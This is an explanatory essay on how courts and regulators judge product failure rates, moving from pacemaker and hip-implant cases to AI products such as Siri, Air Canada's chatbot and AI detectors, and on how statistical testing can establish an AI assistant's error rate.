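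The EU court was applying a safety test, and it relied heavily on the fact that a device failure could kill the patient, which entitled patients to a particularly high level of safety. The ruling is good authority that a claimant may sometimes use the failure rate of a group of products to prove a defect in her own, but much weaker authority that a seventeenfold increase in a small, harmless error would be unlawful.

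### Artificial hips and risks that come with the design

In both pacemaker cases, something had gone wrong with particular groups of devices. In *Gee*, 312 people sued DePuy over artificial hips that the company had made as it intended. The ball and the socket lining were both metal, and they shed tiny particles as they rubbed together. In a small minority of patients, the immune system reacted to the particles and damaged the surrounding tissue. Surgeons had to replace some or all of the hip, an operation called revision.

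Justice Andrews rejected the claimants' main argument, that the hip's tendency to cause this reaction was a defect. Every metal-on-metal hip sheds metal, so treating the tendency as a defect would make every such hip defective, however few patients it harmed. She observed that even penicillin and aspirin can occasionally kill. Under the safety test, a defect had to be something abnormal that raised the risk above the level the public was entitled to expect.

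The claimants argued in the alternative that the DePuy hip was much more likely than others to need revision within ten years. The judge accepted that this could amount to a defect if they proved it. The court would have to choose a suitable comparator, find both revision rates and check that they were reliable, and then decide whether the DePuy hip's risk was materially greater. Even then, it would have to consider all the other circumstances, including the hip's benefits, such as better stability and easier revision, before calling it defective. She thought the public might accept some extra risk of early failure in return for those benefits, but not a much greater one.

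The judge discussed several ten-year revision rates but set none of them as a limit. In 2000, NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments, said that the best artificial hips had a revision rate of 10% or less at ten years and made that the benchmark for choosing one. The judge treated the benchmark as a performance target, and held that a hip could miss it and still be safe enough. If 12% or 13% of one type needed revision and only 6% of another, surgeons would rightly prefer the second, but the first would not necessarily be defective. If half of one type needed revision, while at least 90% of all the others lasted ten years, a court could more easily find a defect.

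The parties disagreed about how large a difference in risk had to be to matter. DePuy's barrister proposed that anything less than double the comparator's risk should be immaterial, noting that the Australian joint registry investigates hips with twice the average revision rate. The claimants' barrister said that three to five times the risk was plainly enough. The judge declined to set a threshold. One of the claimants' own experts, the statistician Alison Smith, had pointed out that doubling a very small risk may still leave a very small risk. The judge added that the kind of harm matters too. A new drug with a 5% greater chance of killing or seriously injuring patients might be defective, while a hip with a 5% revision rate might not be, even if another hip had a rate of 2.5%.

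The judge asked what risk people would have considered acceptable in 2002, when DePuy launched the hip. NICE lowered its benchmark to 5% in 2014, but she considered that irrelevant. Later data showed that older hips had lasted longer than anyone had realised, but this did not raise the standard either. The court could still use later evidence to find out how the DePuy hip itself had performed.

The claimants lost because their figures were unreliable. They relied on a national registry, which recorded revision operations rather than failures. After the medical devices regulator published its first warning about metal-on-metal hips in 2010, surgeons became more willing to operate, and some of their patients turned out not to have the reaction. This raised the recorded rate by an unknown amount. The judge thought the true ten-year rate could well be about 10% or lower. Four of the six claimants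 whose cases the court examined in detail had not had the reaction either, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others v Depuy International Limited Press Summary* (2018).

### A recorded rate of 23% that proved nothing

John Hastings received a different metal-on-metal hip in 2009 and had it revised in 2012. He seemed to have a better chance of winning. In the UK Supreme Court case *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd and another* (2022), the parties had agreed on a test that looks stricter than the one in *Gee*. Apart from trivial differences, the hip had to be no worse than existing alternatives that were not metal-on-metal. In the registry data, its revision rate was 23.2% at ten years, more than twice the NICE benchmark.

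The manufacturers' statistician, Robert Platt, gave several reasons for distrusting that figure. One surgeon had implanted 18 of the hips and revised ten, and another had implanted 77 and revised 25. Without those two surgeons' patients, the rate fell to 14.3%. The registry had removed surgeons with unusual results from the benchmark data, so it was fair to do the same here. The patients were also younger, more active and more often male than most people who receive artificial hips, and such patients tend to wear them out sooner. Publicity about metal-on-metal hips had probably also led to more revisions.

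The 14.3% figure was still above the 10% benchmark. But it came from few patients, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 9.8% to 20.7%. By the usual convention, a hip meets the benchmark if this range includes 10%, so this one just passed. The convention favours products with little data, because a small sample produces a wide range, so passing is weak evidence that a product is good. In court, however, Hastings had to prove that the hip was worse than the alternatives, so the uncertainty counted against him.

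He also relied on official alerts and on the manufacturers' withdrawal of the hip. The Supreme Court accepted that the alerts looked like powerful evidence, but they were based on an early version of the same registry data, which showed a revision rate of 10.7% at four years among 271 patients, and were no more reliable than that data. The manufacturers had withdrawn the hip for commercial reasons, because sales had fallen from 973 in 2008 to 29 in 2011. Surgeons' concerns about metal-on-metal hips in general did not help his case either, because revision rates varied widely between brands.

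The decision in Hastings does not establish that a recorded failure rate of 23% is acceptable, because the claimant's lawyers had agreed that the statistics alone could not prove a defect and had called no statistician of their own. The case shows that a claimant can lose despite an alarming failure rate if he cannot separate the product's effect on that rate from the effects of who used it and how.

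### A painkiller and a faulty car design

A reliable figure for a product's risk may not be enough to win compensation. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v Peterson* (2011), the Full Federal Court of Australia overturned an award to Graeme Peterson because he had not proved that the arthritis drug Vioxx caused his heart attack. The trial judge had found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack, that patients had not been adequately warned, and that the drug was therefore not of merchantable quality. But when a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, about half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and Peterson had several other risk factors.

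Courtney avoided this problem because he was claiming for the operation to remove his pacemaker, and the hazard alert was clearly the reason for it. A shopkeeper would often avoid it too. If an AI assistant enters £910 for an invoice of £190, she can show where the wrong entry came from without statistics, though she might find it harder to prove that it cost her money.

The Australian car cases concern design faults. More than 260,000 Toyota diesel vehicles had an exhaust filter system that could not cope with regular driving at high speed. Some owners saw white smoke and warning lights, while others had no trouble. The trial judge found that none of the vehicles was of acceptable quality, because all had the same weakness when Toyota supplied them. A similar class action against Ford concerned a gearbox with failure-prone components.

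Both cases reached the Full Federal Court in 2023 and the High Court of Australia in 2024, where the main dispute was about money. In the Toyota case, the trial judge had put the loss in value at 17.5% of the price. The Full Federal Court reduced it to 10% to account for a repair that Toyota had developed in 2020. The High Court held that judges must measure the loss as it stood at the time of supply, using what is known about the vehicles by the time of the trial. A buyer can therefore recover money for a car's tendency to fail, even if her own car has not yet failed.

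### Background risk and extra risk

These courts all tolerated some failure. The Australian judges accepted that pacemakers sometimes stop, and the British judges accepted that artificial hips wear out. The claimants had to show a risk beyond that, most obviously by comparing the product with its alternatives. None of the courts set how large the difference had to be. Courtney won with a recorded fault rate of at least 5.5%, against a background rate of perhaps 0.5% to 1%, and the insurers in *Boston Scientific* won with a risk 17 to 20 times the normal one. The fault could be fatal in both cases, so neither decision shows what difference would be enough for a product whose failures only waste people's time.

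The courts' treatment of inherent risks is less consistent. In *Medtel*, the majority relied on a manufacturing anomaly found in only some pacemakers of the same model. There was no anomaly in *Gee*, and Justice Andrews held that a risk inherent in the design was not a defect unless it was abnormally high. The Toyota vehicles had no manufacturing anomaly either, but their design was not good enough. The different legal tests explain part of this inconsistency. A quality test covers whether a car does its job, so a design that fails in ordinary driving can breach it without endangering anyone. Justice Andrews stressed that the safety test does not guarantee performance. She accepted that surgeons in 2002 would probably not have chosen the DePuy hip if they had known its recorded revision rate, but this did not necessarily make it defective.

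A seller can also try to influence the comparison by defining the product narrowly. In *George Wills v Davids*, a 1957 case that Medtel cited, a wholesaler complained that many of its cans of beetroot in vinegar had deteriorated within about 15 months. Canned vegetables, including beetroot in brine, usually lasted three years, but the High Court of Australia found no defect because beetroot in vinegar normally lasted only about a year. Justice Sackville distinguished the case because it concerned a commercial contract. Under the consumer statute, he was inclined to treat the relevant goods as pacemakers in general rather than Medtel's brand.

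### Every customer has the same model

Medtel's main argument would be much weaker if an AI company used it. A pacemaker either had the metal growths or did not, and about nine in ten of the affected patients probably had one that the growths would never cause to fail. With a bookkeeping assistant that runs on the seller's servers, every customer uses the same model, and each answer has its own chance of being wrong. If the assistant makes errors at random on 2% of invoices, a shop that sends it 40 a week has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of seeing no errors in ten weeks, so the seller could hardly claim that the shop happened to get a copy that works.

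Justice Branson's objection to group statistics is also much weaker here. She was unwilling to judge one pacemaker by the record of others, but thousands of answers from one model are a record of that model. A subscriber resembles the grocer who buys the whole case of yoghurt more than the customer who buys one carton, because the subscriber pays for many answers, knows that some will be bad, and cannot tell which without checking. Even Medtel's barrister conceded that the case of yoghurt was unmerchantable. That concession supports judging the service as a whole, but it does not show that a 3% failure rate is too high, because three poisoned cartons are far worse than three misfiled invoices.

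A shared model does not give every customer the same error rate, though, because some send it harder documents than others. A seller could answer a bad overall figure by showing that its customers send unusually difficult documents, much as the manufacturers in *Hastings* pointed to young and active patients. The exact configuration matters too. The hip that Hastings received had a four-year revision rate of 10.7%, but the same ball and socket with a different stem had a rate of 3.7%. Evidence that language models, or even the underlying model, make mistakes would therefore prove little about a particular bookkeeping product built on that model.

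Most errors by AI systems resemble the metal particles more than the solder, because they come from the way the model works and all competing models make some too. A customer who complains only that the assistant sometimes gets invoices wrong would probably lose, as the claimants in *Gee* lost on their main argument. She would have a better case if she could point to something like the solder, such as an update that raised the error rate from 2% to 5% and took her shop from about four errors in five weeks to ten. The previous version would be an obvious comparator, since the seller had supplied it to the same customers for the same work. Her case might be stronger still if she could show what had gone wrong inside the model.

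Without such a change, she would have to compare the assistant with rival assistants. If they misfiled 1.5% of the same invoices, a 2% rate would look like background risk. If they misfiled 0.2%, her shop would see an error nearly every week, compared with one every three months using a rival. That tenfold difference resembles the one in the pacemaker cases, but the harm is so much smaller that a court could still excuse the higher error rate, especially if the assistant was cheap.

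The seller of an AI bookkeeping assistant would probably prefer to have it compared only with other AI products, on the principle that a product should be judged as the kind of thing it is. The customer could answer by citing the hip cases, *Gee* and *Hastings*, in which the courts compared a new technology with the established products that patients would otherwise have received. By that reasoning, the assistant could be compared with ordinary accounting software and perhaps a human bookkeeper. The seller could reply that the assistant saves time and money, and *Gee* suggests that such benefits may justify some extra errors but not a great many.

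The date of the comparison is harder to settle for a subscription. DePuy's hip had to meet the expectations of 2002, when it entered the market. An AI assistant that matched its rivals when a customer signed up may be far behind them two years later, when she is still subscribed. The rule in *Gee* would protect the seller if a court treated the subscription as a single supply on the first day. If the court treated each month as a new supply, the acceptable error rate would fall as rival products improved. None of these cases settles the point, because a hip implant is supplied only once.

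A fair comparison is much easier to make for software than for hips. The surgeons who gave expert evidence in *Gee* agreed that a large randomised trial would have been the best way to compare hips, but following patients for ten years was not realistic. A customer's expert could give the same invoices to two AI assistants and compare the results within a day, which would remove most of the doubt about whose documents were harder. This works only while both assistants are available. Hastings complained that the manufacturers had deprived him of data by withdrawing the hip, and asked the court to make allowance for this. The Supreme Court refused, and a court might also refuse a customer whose supplier had already retired the model she was complaining about.

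## Disputes over the accuracy of software and AI products

Disputes over software and AI have often lacked the failure rates that both sides could argue about in the hip and pacemaker cases, and the outcome has depended more on what the seller said about the product. Companies that advertised an accuracy figure have had to defend it to regulators. Apple advertised its voice assistant without an accuracy figure, and it won in court because the customers suing it would not say how often the assistant should have worked.

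### Siri and the missing percentage

Apple launched the iPhone 4S in October 2011 with Siri, an assistant that took spoken requests to set alarms, send messages or look things up. Seven of the ten commercials for the phone were entirely about Siri, and in them it handled every request easily. Four buyers sued in California. When one of them asked "How do you play an A chord?", Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" The buyers argued that Siri did not work "on a consistent basis", as the commercials had led them to expect.

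In 2014, Judge Claudia Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently dismissed *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, in which buyers claimed that Siri did not work as well as Apple had promised. At an earlier hearing, she had asked the buyers' lawyers how often Siri had to succeed, and whether 90% or 50% would be enough. The lawyers said they did not expect perfection but never gave a figure, so she could not tell what Apple was supposed to have promised or whether Siri had fallen short of it.

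The plaintiffs would still have lost if they had argued that the advertisements promised perfect performance. The judge wrote that reasonable consumers know a company is unlikely to show failed attempts in its own commercials. Demonstrating a feature is unlikely to deceive anyone, she reasoned, unless the seller states that it performs at a certain level. She cited earlier rulings that Google had advertised a phone that could connect to a 3G network without promising that it would stay connected, and that Apple had briefly shown people using an iPad outdoors without promising that it would keep working in sunlight.

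Two of the three appeal judges agreed with her in the Ninth Circuit's *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016), an unpublished, non-binding decision. Judge Silverman dissented, writing that no refrigerator commercial specifies that the refrigerator will "consistently" keep food cold, but reasonable people understand that it will, especially if the commercial demonstrates it. He accepted that Apple might later prove that an occasional mistake by Siri was acceptable.

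Silverman's account of how people watch commercials is more convincing than the majority's, but a refrigerator is a poor comparison for a probabilistic product. People expect a refrigerator to work almost always, and Siri's buyers had said they did not expect that of Siri. They still needed another standard that a court could check.

The plaintiffs in the Siri case could have cited a small test as evidence of its accuracy. A Huffington Post blogger had repeated the seven prompts from one commercial, and Siri responded properly to only two on the first try. If Siri's true success rate on such prompts had been 90%, it would have succeeded on two or fewer in only about one in 5,700 such tests. At a true rate of 50%, it would have done so in 23% of them. The test therefore made a 90% rate very unlikely but could not rule out 50%. A shopkeeper who uses an AI bookkeeping assistant could gather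 more evidence by counting its wrong entries over several months. The Siri case suggests that in a dispute she should state both the error rate she found and the rate she had reason to expect.

The buyers also argued that the advertising was an express warranty. That claim failed partly because they could not point to a specific written promise, and partly because California requires buyers to notify the seller and allow time for a remedy. Their letters gave Apple thirty days, but one buyer sued the day he sent his letter, and two others sued four days after sending theirs.

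### The most basic degree of fitness

Judge Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already rejected a claim under the implied warranty of merchantability in July 2013. She held that the ordinary purpose of an iPhone was to be a smartphone, and nobody had complained that it could not make calls, send texts or run apps. Even if using Siri was part of that purpose, the buyers had to show that the product lacked "even the most basic degree of fitness for ordinary use", and inconvenience was not enough. One buyer had acknowledged that Siri could handle simple requests, such as finding a gas station. The judge allowed the buyers to try again, but they left the implied warranty claim out of their next complaint.

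The seller of a bookkeeping assistant could not use the point about smartphones, because the assistant is the whole product, but the point about basic fitness would help a great deal. An assistant that files 98% of invoices correctly is clearly usable, and one that files 85% correctly might be too. Basic fitness is a much lower standard than the UCC's requirement that goods pass without objection in the trade, which the judge did not discuss. Another court could be stricter, since this was a trial court's ruling on the wording of a complaint. But a shopkeeper suing in California would have to be ready to argue that the assistant was useless to her, perhaps because she had to recheck every entry to find the wrong ones.

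Apple had two other defences. It argued that words such as "amazing" were puffery, meaning sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on, and the judge agreed. It also argued that it had labelled Siri a "beta", or unfinished, product. That was not enough to end the case because the commercials did not mention the label and the website often put it well away from the description of what Siri could do, according to the summary in *Siri, does this complaint state a claim?* (Tushnet, 2013).

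### One wrong answer from an airline

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for one wrong answer from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets on that basis. The airline then refused a refund because its policy, which was stated on another page of the website, excluded applications after travel.

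The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong and made without reasonable care, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a financial loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

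Nobody raised the chatbot's error rate in the Air Canada case. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model. If the airline had proved that it tested the chatbot carefully and found one wrong answer in a thousand, it would have had a better argument that it took reasonable care. The decision does not settle whether that argument would have succeeded, and it does not bind other courts.

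Moffatt did not need to show an error rate because the complaint was about a particular false statement by the airline about its own fares, and the loss was easy to calculate. A shopkeeper could bring a similar claim if her bookkeeping assistant wrongly told her that the subscription was refundable. A misfiled invoice is harder to treat as a statement by the seller, so she would probably have to rely on the quality rules instead. Air Canada would have faced much the same difficulty if it had bought the chatbot from a supplier and wanted its money back, because the one wrong answer that made it liable to Moffatt might not have proved that the chatbot was a bad product.

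### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

The American company Workado sold software meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes the company's claim of over 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the software's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado's customers submitted marketing content. In testing, the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text written by AI, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

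The FTC alleged that Workado's claim of 98% accuracy for its AI detector was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for the claim when it made it. Neither ground required the FTC to decide how accurate an AI detector should be. The second ground is stricter for sellers, because a company can break the rule even if its figure later proves correct.

Workado settled under a 20-year order that bars it from making claims about how well its AI detection products work without competent and reliable evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. It must keep that evidence, post a description of it within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order does not include a fine or refunds. The FTC approved it 3-0 after a public comment period.

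It is less clear what evidence would be good enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. The Workado case at least suggests that a test must use the kind of material customers submit. For example, results on typed invoices from large suppliers would only weakly support a claim about all of a shop's paperwork.

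A shopkeeper cannot sue under the FTC Act, but she could use an advertised 98% accuracy figure in a claim for breach of an express warranty.

### A hallucination rate below 0.001%

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The Texas attorney general alleged that the product was less accurate than the company claimed, and they settled in 2024.

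Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that its reported hallucination rate was accurate, that the rate was the only subject of the settlement, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement. The settlement therefore did not establish the product's true error rate or what rate would be acceptable in a hospital. It lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one year if the company asks.

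The advertised rate of less than one critical hallucination per 100,000 is hard to assess without knowing what it counts. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, the claim implied fewer than about 54 critical hallucinations in all of them. But "critical" excludes errors that somebody judged less serious, so far more summaries could have contained false statements. A hospital could hardly check the claim with a small sample, because it would expect only about one critical hallucination in 100,000 summaries even if the true rate was slightly worse than advertised.

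### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Much of the case concerns violence, self-harm and children, but part of it concerns accuracy. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a reliable aid for almost any daily task when it is "shockingly unreliable". The state also alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. As evidence, the state cites lawyers who used ChatGPT to prepare court filings and submitted false information.

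These are allegations, and "shockingly unreliable" is as hard to measure as "on a consistent basis". Examples of invented court cases show that errors happen, but not how often. The law firm CMS's *LLM let you down?* counts nearly 1,900 reported instances of AI-invented cases in legal proceedings worldwide. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings lawyers prepared with AI and the number of errors nobody noticed. However, Florida may not have to meet the federal pleading rule that defeated the Siri buyers' claims. Its claim about missing warnings is also easier to prove, because the state would mainly need to show that errors were common enough to matter to customers.

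PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, and the total would vary enormously depending on whether a violation is an advertisement, a misled customer or a wrong answer. A win on any of these claims would not settle what merchantability requires of a chatbot. The November 2026 ruling against Anthropic in *Kahn*, which concerned advertised usage limits, does not settle it either.

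Iowa, Arizona, Montana and five other states followed with lawsuits against OpenAI in October, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

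A private case is more like *Moffatt*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the blood supply to the lungs. To prove that the advice was wrong and that he relied on it, he would not need to know how often ChatGPT gets medical questions wrong. That rate could still matter if OpenAI argued that it had taken reasonable care, or that serious errors were too rare to make the product defective. He will probably find it much harder than Moffatt did to prove that the advice caused his loss.

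### Why so few disputes end in a judgment

Software customers rarely reach trial. CMS explains that vendors' contracts often limit or exclude liability so effectively that a claim is not worth its cost, even for a business that negotiated its terms. Consumers usually have less money than the vendor and have clicked to accept terms that favour the vendor.

CMS suggests suing for fraud, because a contract cannot exclude liability for it. A customer might argue that a salesperson's half-truths or silence implied something false about what the AI could do. But the customer would have to prove dishonesty, which is much harder than proving that the product made too many errors. CMS's example of a claim based on implied statements, a case about mortgage investments, failed at trial.

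With so few judgments, the known cases are a poor guide to the error rate a court would tolerate. Siri's buyers lost before the court heard evidence. Workado and Pieces settled, and companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a long dispute. Regulators also have good reason to pick cases with a wide gap between claim and performance, such as a claimed 98% and an actual 53%. They would be much less likely to pursue a company that advertised 98% and achieved 96%, so the lack of such cases does not mean that a two-point gap is lawful.

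### The incentive to publish nothing

When a seller has published an accuracy figure, a court can avoid most of the work that the judges in the hip cases had to do. It does not have to choose a comparator or decide how much extra risk is too much. The parties can test the product on the kind of work the seller described and compare the result with the published figure, though they may still argue about the test.

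The law gives sellers a reason not to publish accuracy figures. Suppose a company tests its bookkeeping assistant and advertises that it files 98% of invoices correctly. If an update reduces that to 96%, the company has probably broken an express promise. A rival whose assistant files only 90% correctly advertises it as "amazing". That is puffery, and on the reasoning in the Siri case a customer would have to show that the assistant lacked the most basic degree of fitness. The rival therefore faces less legal risk, even though its product is less accurate.

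Enforcement can make this worse. Workado could comply with much of its order by deleting the 98% figure and leaving the detector unchanged, because the order doesn't require it to make the product more accurate. It would still have to be careful, since selling a product as a detector implies that it works.

Sellers also take risks when they say nothing about accuracy. Judge Wilken accepted that a true advertisement can mislead by leaving out relevant information, and Florida is making a similar argument about ChatGPT's mistakes. If that argument succeeds, sellers will have another reason to disclose error rates, in addition to the British and Australian rules on disclosed defects. Large customers can also refuse to buy without a performance guarantee.

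A seller can reduce the risk of a dispute by stating what its accuracy figure covers. Workado might have had a defensible claim if it had tested its detector on academic writing and advertised only that result. A company whose assistant files 98% of typed invoices correctly could advertise 95% accuracy for typed invoices and give no figure for handwritten ones. The lower figure would allow for months when accuracy dips, and a shopkeeper with handwritten receipts would know to ask about them before signing up.

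## What testing can prove about an error rate

A seller may advertise that its bookkeeping assistant files 98% of invoices correctly. Either the seller or a shopkeeper who doubts the figure would normally test it by running the assistant on a sample of invoices and counting the errors. How much the count proves depends on the number of invoices, how the tester chose them, and whether someone can reliably tell a right entry from a wrong one.

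### Forty invoices a week

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of invoices wrong and its errors are independent, which means that an error on one invoice makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. It then has a 98% chance of filing any one invoice correctly, and a 0.98⁴⁰ chance, or about 45%, of filing a whole week's 40 invoices correctly. The chance of at least one error in the week is therefore

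1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

If each invoice independently has a probability *p* of containing an error, the probability of at least one error in *n* invoices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula also works for other units of failure. If each invoice has four details and errors fall on them independently, an error rate of 2% per invoice corresponds to about 0.5% per detail.

| Unit | Share with no errors |
|---|---|
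| One detail | 99.5% |
| One invoice | 98% |
| One week (40 invoices) | 45% |
| Four weeks (160 invoices) | 4% |

The seller could truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy to a shopkeeper who would end up with a mistake in her books in more than half of all weeks. For 95% of her weeks to be error-free, the assistant could misfile only about one invoice in 780.

An average can also hide large differences between shops. Suppose every shop receives one invoice a week from each of 40 regular suppliers, and the assistant always misreads the layouts of 2% of suppliers and never misreads the others. It would misfile 2% of invoices overall, but about 55% of shops would see at least one error every week and the other 45% would see none.

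### How many error-free invoices are enough

If the seller tests the assistant on a few dozen invoices and finds no errors, the result may just be luck. An assistant with an error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* invoices without an error. To support a claim that the rate is below *p* at 95% confidence, the test must be long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

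To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%, an assistant must process 149 invoices without an error. A rate below 1% takes 299 error-free invoices, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. Here, 95% confidence means that an assistant with a true error rate of 2% or more would pass the 149-invoice test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 2%.

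A test that allows no errors often rejects good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 149 invoices without an error. Engineers call the risk of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. A longer test that allows some errors can reduce the producer's risk without increasing the consumer's. For example, one error in 236 invoices supports a rate below 2%, just as no errors in 149 does.

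The seller has to choose the rule before testing starts, though. If it runs the 149-invoice test five times on fresh invoices and reports only the best result, an assistant with a 2% error rate has a 22% chance of being reported as making no errors.

### Ten errors in 500

A longer test will usually turn up some errors. If the assistant misfiles 10 of 500 invoices, the best single estimate of its error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The simplest 95% confidence interval is

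2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500)

or 0.8% to 3.2%. This formula assumes that test results vary around the true rate in a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when errors are few. If a test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the system were perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked the formula on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true figure only 92.5% of the time.

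They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval. For 10 errors in 500 questions, the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 3.6%, and a stricter method, Clopper-Pearson, gives 0.96% to 3.65%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the simple formula for evaluations with many questions. This test has 500 questions but only ten errors, so the simple formula puts the top of the range about 0.4 percentage points too low.

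So 10 errors in 500 invoices don't prove whether the assistant is at least 98% accurate, and the shopkeeper would need over 12 weeks to process that many. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many invoices. With 60 errors in 3,000, the interval is 1.6% to 2.6%, but she would need 75 weeks to process that many. The seller, with thousands of customers, may process them in an hour.

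Comparing two assistants can take even more invoices. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 0.2%, a tester needs several hundred invoices for each assistant. Detecting the difference between 2% and 1.5% takes about 11,000 each. Miller advises giving both systems the same questions, because some of the random variation then cancels out. By his formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Even so, neither side in a dispute could prove a half-percentage-point difference with a few hundred invoices.

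### Invoices that resemble one another

Suppose the 500 invoices came from 50 suppliers, ten from each, and all ten errors were on invoices from one supplier with an unusual layout. The test has then found only one problem. Miller's correction for related questions raises the standard error (the typical gap between a test result and the true rate) from 0.6 percentage points to 2.0. The result then gives about as much information as one error in 50 invoices, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 10.5%.

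Miller found an effect of almost the same size in real data. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and correcting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Testers can also create the problem by rewording a small set of questions. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals, so its designers calculated error bars that allow for the overlap.

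Running the same invoices again doesn't help much either. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each,

variance of the average = (variation between tasks + run-to-run variation ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. A seller who tests a system on 25 invoices, 20 times each, has 500 results but still knows little about how it handles other invoices.

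Assuming independence is equally risky when one system checks another. If two models each misfile 2% of invoices, both will be wrong on only 0.04% if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that 10% of invoices are hard, and each model misfiles a fifth of those and none of the rest. Both models will then be wrong on 0.4% of invoices, ten times as many, even if neither influences the other. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained failures of conventional software this way. In an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separate versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

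### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs are still the way to measure consistency. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of *k* attempts. The older pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k equals *p*ᵏ (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) and pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

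The scores differ sharply for the two assistants compared earlier, which have the same 20% error rate but very different consistency.

| Assistant | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k suits code, because a programmer can run automatic checks on several attempts and keep one that works. A shopkeeper has no such check and would have to read the invoice herself to pick the correct entry out of five. Pass^k is closer to what she needs from an assistant that files the same supplier's bill every month. The two figures can be far apart. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), one model had a pass@20 of 93.89% and a pass^20 of 17.60%.

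A tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an assistant succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, a simple estimate of pass^5 is 80% to the fifth power, or 33%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this method overstates pass^k on average. Yao and colleagues' estimator instead calculates the share of all possible sets of five runs from the 20 in which all five succeeded, which is 28%. The tester must do this for each task and then average the results, because the overall success rate doesn't show the difference between the two assistants in the table.

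### Test invoices and real invoices

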